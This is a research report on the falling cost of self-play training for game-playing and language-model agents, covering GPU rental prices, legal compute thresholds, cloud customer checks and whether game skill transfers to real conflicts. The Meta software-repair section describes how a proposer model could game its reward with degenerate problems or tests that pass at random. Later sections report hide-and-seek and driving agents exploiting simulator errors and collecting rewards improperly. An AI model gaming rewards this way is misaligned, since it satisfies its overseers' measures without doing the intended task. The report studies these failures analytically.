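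Meta's experiment applies the same idea to real software. A model with 32 billion parameters first damages a working program and removes the tests that would reveal the fault. It then tries to repair the damaged program, given the removed tests as a description of what the program should do. Its failed repairs become further problems. The researchers supplied installed programs, but no bug reports, no tests marked as relevant and no instructions for running tests.

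After 150 training steps, the share of problems the model solved had risen by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The measurement error on SWE-bench Verified is about two points. Throughout training, the model outperformed one trained on human-written issue descriptions and tests for the same programs. Wei and colleagues used 512 H100s but do not say for how long. One day on that hardware is 12,288 GPU-hours, four times the total used for Ataraxos.

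In both projects, training the model to choose the right difficulty mattered little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its instructions, the average score fell by 1.4 points. At Meta, rewarding the model for the difficulty of its bugs made almost no difference. The instructions mattered more. A model told only to introduce bugs made trivial one-line changes, and it learned more when told to remove large pieces of code or undo old improvements. A steady supply of new bugs also worked better than a fixed collection from earlier runs.

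Wei and colleagues doubt that much longer self-play of this kind would keep helping. In chess, a player can beat an improving opponent only by playing better, but a proposer can earn its full reward without teaching the solver anything useful. For example, it could set ever longer multiplications, adjusting their length until the solver fails often enough, or write a test that passes at random with the ideal probability. They recommend stopping before the proposer finds such strategies, and basing the problems on a large variety of real code or documents. If they are right, extra compute will not produce steady progress here as it did for AlphaZero.

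A model that practises only with a Python interpreter can learn everything about Python but little about the software that people have built with it. SPICE, a 2025 system, addresses this by drawing its problems from a collection of documents.

### Hundreds of games instead of three

SPIRAL relies on three hand-written games, which limits how far this kind of training can scale. For *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write many more two-player games. Their comparison runs also show a drawback of using only a few simple games. When four models trained on SPIRAL's three games, the share of draws rose from about 10% to between 25% and 31%, while on the larger collection it stayed between 3% and 15%.

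Each new game fits into one of three templates, for board games, betting games and negotiations. The template contains the code that assigns rewards and hides private information, and GPT-5 can change only the rules of play. A different model then programs the game again from the written description, and the researchers discard the game if the two versions ever produce different results. This catches mistakes that other checks miss, such as a program that declares the loser to be the winner, because the rewards still add up to zero and every game still ends normally. GPT-5 proposed 80 games, of which 26 survived. Together with SPIRAL's three games and variations in rules, size and notation, they gave 336 variants.

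With so many variants, each one comes up only rarely, and SPIRAL's running averages become unreliable. GameSmith plays every selected variant five times and compares each result with

b = (4 × y + 4 × m) / 8

where y is the average result of the other four games for the same role, and m is a prediction based on earlier results with similar rules and sizes. If y is 0.5 and m is 0.1, then b is 0.3. A further term adjusts for how good the current position is.

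Before self-play, GameSmith trains the model to imitate Qwen3-32B's play and written reasoning in games the larger model played against itself, a step called distillation. The table shows mean scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. As a control, the researchers also distilled the same amount of text from Qwen3-32B's answers to ordinary reasoning problems.

| Model | Before | Distilled from non-game problems | Distilled from games | Distilled from games, then self-play |
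|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, distillation accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained. The non-game problems brought 15.3 points, so most of that improvement does not depend on games. Games were better than the other problems by 1.7 to 3.3 points on three models and worse by 5.8 points on Mistral-Nemo. The main advantage of games is practical, because a game program determines the winner, while the non-game problems came from datasets with known correct answers.

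When the researchers removed the written reasoning from the training data and kept only the moves, Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell from 45.5 to 28.8, because the model started answering test questions without reasoning through them first.

Self-play itself added between 0.3 and 2.8 points, though part of this may be chance. Li and colleagues chose one of several saved versions of each self-play model, but always used the final version of the distilled models. Two self-play runs with only slightly different settings were up to 1.7 points apart at the same stage of training. The gains of 0.3 and 0.9 points could therefore be noise, while those of 2.4 and 2.8 are more convincing. When self-play on the many games used SPIRAL's running averages instead of the new method, Mistral-Nemo and GLM-4 ended slightly below their distilled scores. The researchers compared self-play only with other forms of self-play,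 so it is unclear whether using the same computing on ordinary mathematics problems would have helped more.

The training also did not produce strong players. Li and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter model on 54 variants it had not seen in training, in best-of-three series against Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. It won 39.7% of the series after distillation and 42.5% after self-play.

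The twelve self-play runs, which include the comparisons with SPIRAL's method, took about 9,100 GPU-hours, or roughly 760 each. The Generals.io agent needed only 672 GPU-hours to become the best player in its game. Li and colleagues do not name their GPUs, but the number of cores and the memory match the H100. Each run learned from 200 batches of 128 decisions, or about 34 decisions per GPU-hour. A language model can learn from so few decisions only because it has already learned so much before self-play begins. Ataraxos, also on H100s, learned from about 19 million examples per GPU-hour.

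### What the base model costs and what self-play adds

The cost of that earlier knowledge can be estimated in the same way as the cost of a move. Learning from a token takes about six operations per parameter, three times as many as generating it. Current small models learn from trillions of tokens. If a model with 4 billion parameters learned from 10 trillion, a cautious assumption, its pretraining took

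6 × 4 × 10⁹ parameters × 10¹³ tokens = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP

That is 24 times the working figure for AlphaZero's chess run and would take about 170,000 GPU-hours on H100s at 40% utilization. The table compares this with the additional training. The GameSmith figures are averages over models of different sizes.

| Stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model (estimate) | 170,000 |
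| SPIRAL self-play, Qwen3-4B | 200 |
| GameSmith distillation, per run | 23 |
| GameSmith self-play, per run | 760 |

Self-play thus adds less than half a percent to the cost of the base model. Alibaba has already paid for the pretraining, and it publishes the parameters of the Qwen models used in these experiments under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. A small group pays only for the added training, which at the price used for Ataraxos is about $2,000 or less per run.

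Distillation improves scores far more per GPU-hour than self-play. On the averages above, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 17.0 points in about 23 GPU-hours, and self-play added another 2.4 in about 760. Distillation also needs little data, since the scores stopped rising after about 1,000 recorded examples of play. But it requires a stronger model to imitate. On the same assumption, pretraining Qwen3-32B took eight times as much computing as pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model, and its developer has paid for that too.

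The 23 GPU-hours don't include the computing that Qwen3-32B needed to play the games, the price of having GPT-5 write them, or the computing used for experiments. All the runs in the GameSmith study took about 14,000 GPU-hours in total, 18 times as many as an average self-play run.

Larger models are expensive to train further, even when their parameters are freely available. Each token from a 32-billion-parameter model takes eight times as much arithmetic as one from a 4-billion-parameter model, and realistic tasks such as software repair need far more text than a move in tic-tac-toe. Meta's model could use up to 131,072 tokens of context for a single problem. Absolute Zero's results suggest that larger models gain more from this training, so the most useful self-play may still require hardware on the scale of Meta's 512 GPUs.

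## What a small lab or rogue group could pay for

The costs given so far use rental prices from different years, mostly 2018 and 2025, so a fair comparison needs one current price. The H100 is a convenient unit because several recent teams trained on it and many companies rent it out.

### Renting an H100 in late 2026

In mid-October 2026, an index of actual rentals was $2.74 per GPU-hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that Nebius, a cloud company, raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. The calculations below use $3 per GPU-hour. At Nebius's new price, the GPU costs would be 50% higher.

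Older chips became more expensive to rent in 2026, though they normally get cheaper as newer ones arrive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reports that H100 rents rose 63% in a single month, based on data from the startup Ornn. A later Ornn figure, in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, was only 35% above the January level, so rents must also have fallen at some point in the year.

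The hourly price of Nvidia's B300, one of the newest chips, fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in November, though it had been $4.55 a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). Small groups would benefit most if Elon Musk is right that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs where network speed matters little, and rising for large, well-connected ones (IBTimes UK, *'Actually Online Right Now'*).

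Finding the chips can be harder than paying for them. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. Most rentals run for six months or longer. At the March contract price, 16 H100s for six months would cost about $165,000, although the Stratego program Ataraxos needed that many for only a week.

### OpenAI Five at today's prices

At 35% of an H100's peak speed, one GPU-hour provides

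990 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

OpenAI's figure of 770 PFLOP/s-days for OpenAI Five is about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. That much computation would take about 53,000 H100-hours and cost $160,000. Rerun would take about 10,000 H100-hours and cost $31,000. A small lab with $1 million could apparently afford either.

But these figures cover only the GPUs that updated the network. Those that chose the heroes' actions bring the totals to $210,000 and $42,000, and the CPUs that ran the game add far more. Nebius charges $0.015 an hour for one virtual CPU, the unit in which cloud companies rent out processors. If each of Rerun's CPUs counts as one such unit, they cost

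51,200 CPUs × 55 days × 24 hours × $0.015 ≈ $1.0 million

At 2018 prices, the CPUs accounted for about a quarter of Rerun's cost. Now they account for about 96%, because GPUs have become much faster while the price of a CPU-hour has not fallen. The original OpenAI Five used between 80,000 and 172,800 CPUs over 180 days, so its CPU time would cost $5 million to $11 million.

The CPU estimate could be too high or too low. Current processors are faster than those of 2018, so fewer might be enough. But Nebius charges separately for memory, at $0.0045 per gigabyte-hour. If each copy of the game needed four gigabytes, the bill would more than double.

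### Every case at one price

The next table applies the same prices to the other systems. One H100-hour replaces about nine V100-hours if the H100 runs at 35% of its peak speed and the V100 at 30%. The figure for AlphaZero's 13-day Go run is the chess estimate scaled up in proportion to TPU-hours. For runs that developers measured in H100-hours or H200-hours, the FLOP figures are converted from those hours at 35% of peak speed. A dash means the game needs little CPU time or runs on the GPU.

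| System | Year | FLOP | H100-hours | GPU cost | CPU cost | Smallest sufficient budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertil Braun's chess program | 2026 | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 480 on gaming cards | $43 | – | Individual |
| SPIRAL, 4 billion parameters | 2025 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 200 | $600 | – | Individual |
| Generals.io agent | 2026 | 8 × 10²⁰ | 672 on H200s | $2,400 | – | Individual |
| KataGo, first run | 2019 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1,300 | $4,000 | – | Individual |
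| Ataraxos | 2025 | 4 × 10²¹ | 3,072 | $9,200 | – | Individual |
| Second adversary against KataGo | 2022 | 4 × 10²¹ | 3,100 | $9,400 | – | Individual |
| AlphaZero, chess | 2017 | 10²² | 8,000 | $24,000 | – | Small lab |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 2017 | 2.8 × 10²² | 22,000 | $67,000 | – | Small lab |
| ELF OpenGo | 2019 | 9 × 10²² | 70,000 | $210,000 | – | Small lab |
| TStarBot-X | 2020 | 2.7 × 10²² | 22,000 | $65,000 | $280,000 | Small lab |
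| DeepNash | 2022 | 2–3 × 10²³ | 170,000–260,000 | $0.5–0.8 million | – | Small lab |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 2017 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 265,000 | $0.8 million | – | Small lab |
| AlphaZero, Go, 13 days | 2018 | 3.5 × 10²³ | 280,000 | $0.8 million | – | Small lab |
| Rerun | 2019 | 1.7 × 10²² | 14,000 | $42,000 | $1.0 million | Well-funded group |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 2 × 10²³ | 160,000 | $0.5 million | $0.8 million | Well-funded group |
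| OpenAI Five | 2019 | 9 × 10²² | 71,000 | $210,000 | $5–11 million | Well-funded group |

The three runs above $1 million all trained agents for commercial video games, and CPUs account for most of the cost of each. All the board-game runs fit a small lab's budget. AlphaZero's 13-day Go run used about 20 times as much arithmetic as Rerun but would now cost less.

Several systems are so close to a budget limit that a slightly different price or chip count would move them across it. Ataraxos would cost $8,400 at the October transaction price and $13,800 at Nebius's list price, so an individual with $10,000 could afford it only at the lower price. AlphaStar would cost slightly less than $1 million if its "TPUs" were single chips. DeepNash would cost more than $1 million if each of its nodes was a board with four chips.

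The FLOP estimates are uncertain too. Epoch AI considers the best estimates in its database accurate to within a factor of three, and the weakest to within a factor of 30. An error of up to threefold in either direction would put the cost of AlphaZero's chess run between $8,000 and $72,000.

The table leaves out Meta's self-play training run for software repair, whose length is unknown. Its 512 H100s would cost about $37,000 a day, so a small lab could pay for about 27 days of training.

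### Costs beyond the final run

A group that has to develop its own method must also pay for experiments. The Generals.io and OpenAI Five projects took about five times as much computing as a single clean run, and the GameSmith study took 18 times as much. Ataraxos would cost $46,000 with a factor of five and $166,000 with a factor of 18. Either is too much for the individual but well within the small lab's limit.

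Salaries can exceed the computing bill. Six researchers developed Ataraxos. If each were paid $150,000 a year and the work took one year, their pay would total $900,000, nearly a hundred times the price of the final run. Committed volunteers might work for free, but the group would still need people who can tell why a training run has stopped improving.

Some of that work goes into the simulator. Rewriting Dota 2 to run on GPUs might eliminate most of Rerun's $1.0 million CPU bill. At the same salary, that saving would pay for almost seven years of one programmer's work, which may not be enough to reproduce such a large game exactly. AI tools are making this work cheaper. SemiAnalysis expected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to account for more than 20% of daily commits (recorded changes to code) by the end of 2026. But programmers simulating a real conflict would have no existing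 rules to copy.

Running the finished agent is usually cheap, and Ataraxos costs about a tenth of a cent per move. Renting one H100 for a year to keep Ataraxos available at all times would cost about $26,000, nearly three times what its training cost.

### How quickly the price may fall

GPU rental prices rose in 2026, interrupting a long decline in the price of computation. In 2018, a V100 at $1.56 an hour would have provided about 8.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar. An H100 at $3 an hour provides about 4.2 × 10¹⁷, nearly five times as much, which means the amount doubled every three and a half years. The improvement was probably faster, because V100s cost more than $1.56 an hour at the time. Epoch AI found in 2023, using purchase prices, that the performance of machine-learning GPUs per dollar doubled about every two years.

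Better algorithms have reduced costs faster. A 2024 study by researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given performance halved every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If self-play improved at the same rate and rental prices stayed the same, a run that costs $1 million today would cost $10,000 in about four and a half years, with a range of roughly three to eight years based on that interval.

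Individual self-play results do not settle whether that rate is right. Ataraxos cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash three years later, an eightfold reduction each year, partly because of newer chips. In chess, Braun's program used less than a hundredth of AlphaZero's operations nine years later, a reduction of about 1.7 times a year, though it is probably weaker. These are well-known successes, so the typical project may have improved less.

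Faster GPUs alone would hardly reduce the cost of Rerun, because most of that cost is for CPUs. Methods that learn from fewer games would reduce both CPU and GPU costs.

A group that starts from a language model can also get a better one over time at no cost. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that freely available models often match the abilities of expensive proprietary ones within a year.

### Thresholds in the law

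Several laws use training-compute thresholds to decide which AI developers have special duties. At $3 per H100-hour, the three budgets compare with those thresholds as follows.

| Budget | H100-hours | FLOP | Thresholds within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, $10,000 | 3,300 | 4 × 10²¹ | None |
| Small lab, $1 million | 330,000 | 4 × 10²³ | EU, 10²³ |
| Well-funded group, $100 million | 33 million | 4 × 10²⁵ | EU, 10²³ and 10²⁵ |

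In the EU, training a model with more than 10²³ FLOP is a sign that it counts as general-purpose, which brings duties such as documentation. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also require that the model be able to generate language, images or video. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, AlphaZero's 13-day Go run, DeepNash and probably AlphaStar used more than 10²³ FLOP, but none of these systems can generate such output, so they would not count as general-purpose.

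The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test for dangers and report serious incidents. The largest run in the cost table used about a thirtieth of that amount. The act's preamble includes synthetic data generation in training compute, which would seem to cover the games that a self-play program produces.

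Language models such as Qwen are general-purpose, so self-play with them is closer to what the EU rules cover. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. SPIRAL's self-play used less than half a percent of the original compute.

California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $240 million, more than any of the three budgets. It also covers only models designed for a wide range of tasks, and its strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue test. A rogue group with a dangerous model would still fall below that revenue threshold.

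These limits make sense if the main danger comes from the largest general-purpose models, and they spare universities and small companies the paperwork. They do little about cheap specialised agents. To cover Ataraxos, the limit would have to be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, an amount of computing that an individual can afford.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a precedent for a lower limit in one field. It required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the limit was 10²³ for models trained mainly with biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A similar rule for strategic agents would need a definition that separates a dangerous agent from a chess program, and that definition could not be based on compute.

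The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has made a stricter proposal. Its 2025 draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and place clusters of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, under monitoring. No government has adopted it. The case for such a low limit is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so a high limit covers less each year. The main objection is that, as Fogelson and colleagues note, once cheap models have advanced abilities, regulation needs either the cooperation of very many developers or enforcement through the chips themselves, which would require new technology and considerable political will.

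### Checks on customers

Cloud companies could also check who rents their processors. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. According to the law firm Blank Rome, these companies would also have to report foreigners known to be training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and the department could restrict access for particular people or countries. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

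According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the government argued that foreign attackers use American cloud services to harm critical infrastructure, and that other industries already carry out similar identity checks. The identity check would apply to small foreign customers too. The reporting duty would probably not cover a game-playing agent, because it concerns large models with possible uses in cyberattacks.

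A newer rule goes further but has a narrower target. On 15 November 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued restrictions on remote access, which means using advanced chips in someone else's data centre. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from evading existing export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. It requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or any of the listed countries. These are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

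The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates this measure by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length of the numbers it works with, in bits. For H100s working with 16-bit numbers, the limit is therefore

12,000,000 / (990 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

which agrees with the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA's report. Renting 750 H100s costs about $54,000 a day, so the rule is aimed at large companies. Ataraxos needed 16.

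The rule also requires suppliers to ask about a data centre's customers. If a foreign data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that companies already providing access above the threshold have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence.

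WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it more authority over such services, but Congress has not passed it. The rule takes effect when it appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It had not appeared when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November, but Jones Day gives 19 November as the date of issue, which may be the publication date.

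The Business Times reports that the new restrictions left Asian data centres with spare capacity, which they tried to sell to American customers. Ronit Jain, whose company tracks these prices, links the fall in the B300's price to this extra supply. Restrictions on one group of customers may therefore make computing slightly cheaper for everyone else, at least for a while.

The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues against wide customer checks, warning that they would threaten privacy, discourage speech and slow innovation. It accepts checks in limited cases, such as early access to the most advanced systems, but recommends trying heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cybersecurity before broader ones. It also expresses doubt that regulators and AI companies can distinguish risky work from routine work. This objection is particularly strong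 for self-play because training an agent for a war game and training one for Stratego can look much the same to a company that only rents out the processors. An identity check avoids this problem because the provider needs to know only who the customer is, but it gives little warning about a group with no record of causing harm.

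## Whether skill learned in games carries over to real conflicts

The falling price of self-play raises the worry that someone with a few thousand dollars might train an agent that outwits people in a real conflict. An individual can now pay for a training run that produces a superhuman player of Stratego, a war game that involves bluff and hidden information, as real conflicts do. Sokota and colleagues, who built Ataraxos, name financial markets, military conflict and negotiation as examples of settings with hidden information.

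The conclusion follows only if four conditions hold.

1. Someone can build a simulator of the real situation.
2. The simulator is fast enough for millions of practice rounds and accurate enough to make the practice useful.
3. Winning in the simulator, against copies of oneself, is the right goal.
4. The skill survives outside the simulator.

Sokota and colleagues state the first two conditions when they describe their method as practical where people can build "fast, accurate simulators". The games they tested it on, including the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, all have exact written rules.

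### Tool use in hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment tested whether skills from self-play help with other tasks. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite rewards, and neither team earned anything for touching the objects.

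After about 25 million games, the hiding agents built shelters from boxes and locked them in place. The seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps far away. Reaching this stage took 132 million games, or 31.7 billion frames, and 34 hours of training. When the researchers cut the amount of data used for each training update to a quarter or less, the agents never got that far.

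By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to get around the defence by climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. This worked only because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building. Other agents exploited errors in the simulated physics.

Tricks that exploit an error in the simulator do no harm in a game, but an agent trained for a real conflict would fail if its best strategy relied on one. Box riding appeared only after almost three times as many games as the ramp defence, so a shorter run would not have exposed the problem.

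Baker and colleagues then gave the trained agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, and compared their performance with that of untrained networks and of agents that had been rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did better on three tasks, such as returning to a starting point after locking a box. They were slightly worse than the agents rewarded for exploring at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight.

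The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek agents learned it slightly more slowly than an untrained network and reached the same final performance, even though hiders had built shelters throughout most of their training. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse easily. All five tasks took place in the same simulated world, so transferring skills to the real world would be a much larger step.

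### Driving in unfamiliar traffic

Self-play driving provides better evidence that skills can carry over. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a network at Apple that controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in simulated traffic. It covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. The researchers put the price at less than $5 per million km, so the whole run cost less than

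1,600 × $5 = $8,000

which is within an individual's budget.

Each simulated driver received its own random mixture of rewards and penalties. Some drove cautiously, others often ran red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. No driver could see the others' mixtures, so the network had to learn to cope with unpredictable behaviour. This provided some of the variety that AlphaStar got from a league, but with only one network to train.

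The researchers tested the network on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training it on any of them. The simulators, maps and surrounding traffic differed from those used in training, but the network beat the best specialised program on each benchmark. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the network's fault.

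However, the network had been tested only in simulation, although nuPlan and Waymax use scenes recorded on real roads. It also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, instead of working them out from camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge both limits. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses the second and reports that driving skill from self-play carried over to real camera images after light adaptation.

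The Apple network also averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in its own simulator, while American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. This comparison is weak evidence about safety on real roads, because all the other drivers in the test were copies of the network with settings that favoured safety.

Later teams have had more trouble. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to use similar methods for a car in Tartu, Estonia. The trained drivers fell short of Apple's results on CARLA and Waymax. They collected rewards improperly at traffic lights, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that even 10¹¹ steps of self-play alone did not prepare drivers for traffic that behaved differently from their own. It credits Apple's random mixtures of rewards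 with solving this problem.

The Apple researchers call their reward minimalistic. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026; Eugene Vinitsky worked on both papers) counts nine individually tuned terms in that reward and calls such tuning laborious and brittle. The terms include penalties for running red lights and leaving the lane, so the designers had already built a good deal of knowledge about driving into the reward. A group that trains an agent for an unfamiliar conflict may not know what to reward.

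Cornelisse and colleagues used a simpler reward: +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. This reward did not penalize driving on the wrong side, and agents trained by self-play can settle on conventions that work with copies of themselves but not with people. They therefore added a penalty for departing from the behavior of a network trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. In tests among recorded human drivers, the share of scenarios with a collision that was the agent's fault fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. Training took 15 hours on one consumer GPU. The test covers only part of the problem, because recorded drivers cannot react to the agent.

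### Why the theory stops at two players

Self-play has strong theoretical support in two-player zero-sum games. An agent that reaches a Nash equilibrium of a balanced game will not lose on average, no matter who the opponent is or how it learned to play.

The guarantee does not hold when players need to cooperate. Suppose two allies must each choose to attack in the north or the south, and each gains a point only if they choose the same place. Always choosing north is an equilibrium, and so is always choosing south. A program that practises with copies of itself may settle on north and get a perfect score. It will then score zero with people who always go south, and more practice with its copies will not help.

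Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this remains true even with infinite computing power. In their clearest example, agents that learned to communicate only by talking to one another would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

OpenAI Five avoided the problem because it controlled a whole team, which makes Dota 2 equivalent to a two-player game. Self-play has also worked in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate. Real conflicts often involve allies, neutral parties and negotiations, so they may be more like Diplomacy than poker.

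### Diplomacy with and without human data

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. Only one can win outright, but players can hardly advance without help from one another's units. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, studied a version called no-press, in which players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data. In a two-player version of the game, DORA averaged 78% against top human players, after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, the researchers tested DORA with SearchBot, an older program that had learned from human games, by putting one copy of one agent among six copies of the other. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

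| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA did poorly among SearchBots, and SearchBot did even worse among DORAs. Agents from two training runs of the same program also could not play well together. The agents in each run seem to have developed their own way of cooperating, which put any outsider at a disadvantage. The agent that started from human games did far better among human-like players.

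The 2022 project kept human play as a guide throughout training. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, as AlphaStar had, and gave each player the goal of maximising

score − λ × D(player, human)

where λ sets how strongly the player stays close to human habits. If h(a) is the probability that a person chooses action a and Q(a) is the action's expected score, the search eventually chooses a with a probability proportional to

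h(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

If people choose one action 90% of the time and another 10%, but the second is worth 0.1 more, a player with λ = 0.1 chooses the second action 23% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. The new agent, Diplodocus, modelled other players as having a range of λ values and used a low value for most of its own moves, so it could account for human-like behaviour from others while playing more strongly itself.

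The agents played 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26% and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The error margins are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its advantage over DORA is clear.

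Human data fixed the problem, but only because people had already played and recorded many games of Diplomacy. DORA also had weaknesses in the two-player version, where players have no need to cooperate. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program specifically to exploit DORA, and that program won about 90% of the time.

### Which conflicts people can simulate

The next table compares what a simulator would need in several fields. The entries for markets and combat are based on the nature of each field rather than on self-play experiments.

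| Field | What developers can copy exactly | What they have to guess | How they can check the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | All the rules | Nothing | Replays and matches |
| Driving | Roads and vehicle motion, closely | Other people's driving | Large collections of recorded driving |
| Computer networks | Software and machines | Users and attackers | Tests on networks of virtual machines |
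| Markets | Trading rules | Other traders' strategies | Price records, which do not react to new trades |
| Combat | Some equipment and terrain | Decisions, morale and politics | Exercises and a few past wars |
| Persuasion | Almost nothing | The person | Experiments with people |

**Computer networks.** Researchers can run real software on virtual machines, but this is slow. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested agents that defend a network of 37 virtual machines. Each test lasted two hours. Ataraxos trained on 163 million games, and that many tests on one copy of the network would take

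163 million × 2 hours ≈ 37,000 years

A defender might need far less practice than that, but the researchers still found training on virtual machines too slow. They trained their agents in a simpler simulator and used the full network only for testing.

One of the trained agents consistently scored better than hand-written rules that reacted to every alert. The score included both the damage from the attack and the disruption from defending against it. Five people with experience analysing logs scored best, because they were better at recognising false alarms. The attacker was an automated tool, so the experiment does not show how the agents would fare against a person who adapts. Most of the earlier studies Nyberg and colleagues reviewed had tested agents only in simulation.

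*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that agents can learn quirks of a simulator and then behave unpredictably on a real network. Copying the machines accurately is feasible, but a simulator also needs realistic users and attackers. According to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), real attackers do not take turns and may behave in ways no one has seen before.

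A simulator for persuasion has to imitate people, and language models are the obvious candidates. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. On a 0–100 scale of human likeness, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7.

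The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at once and seldom objected to mistakes, so the customer-service agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Someone who is being manipulated has more reason to resist than a customer, so simulating that person is probably even harder.

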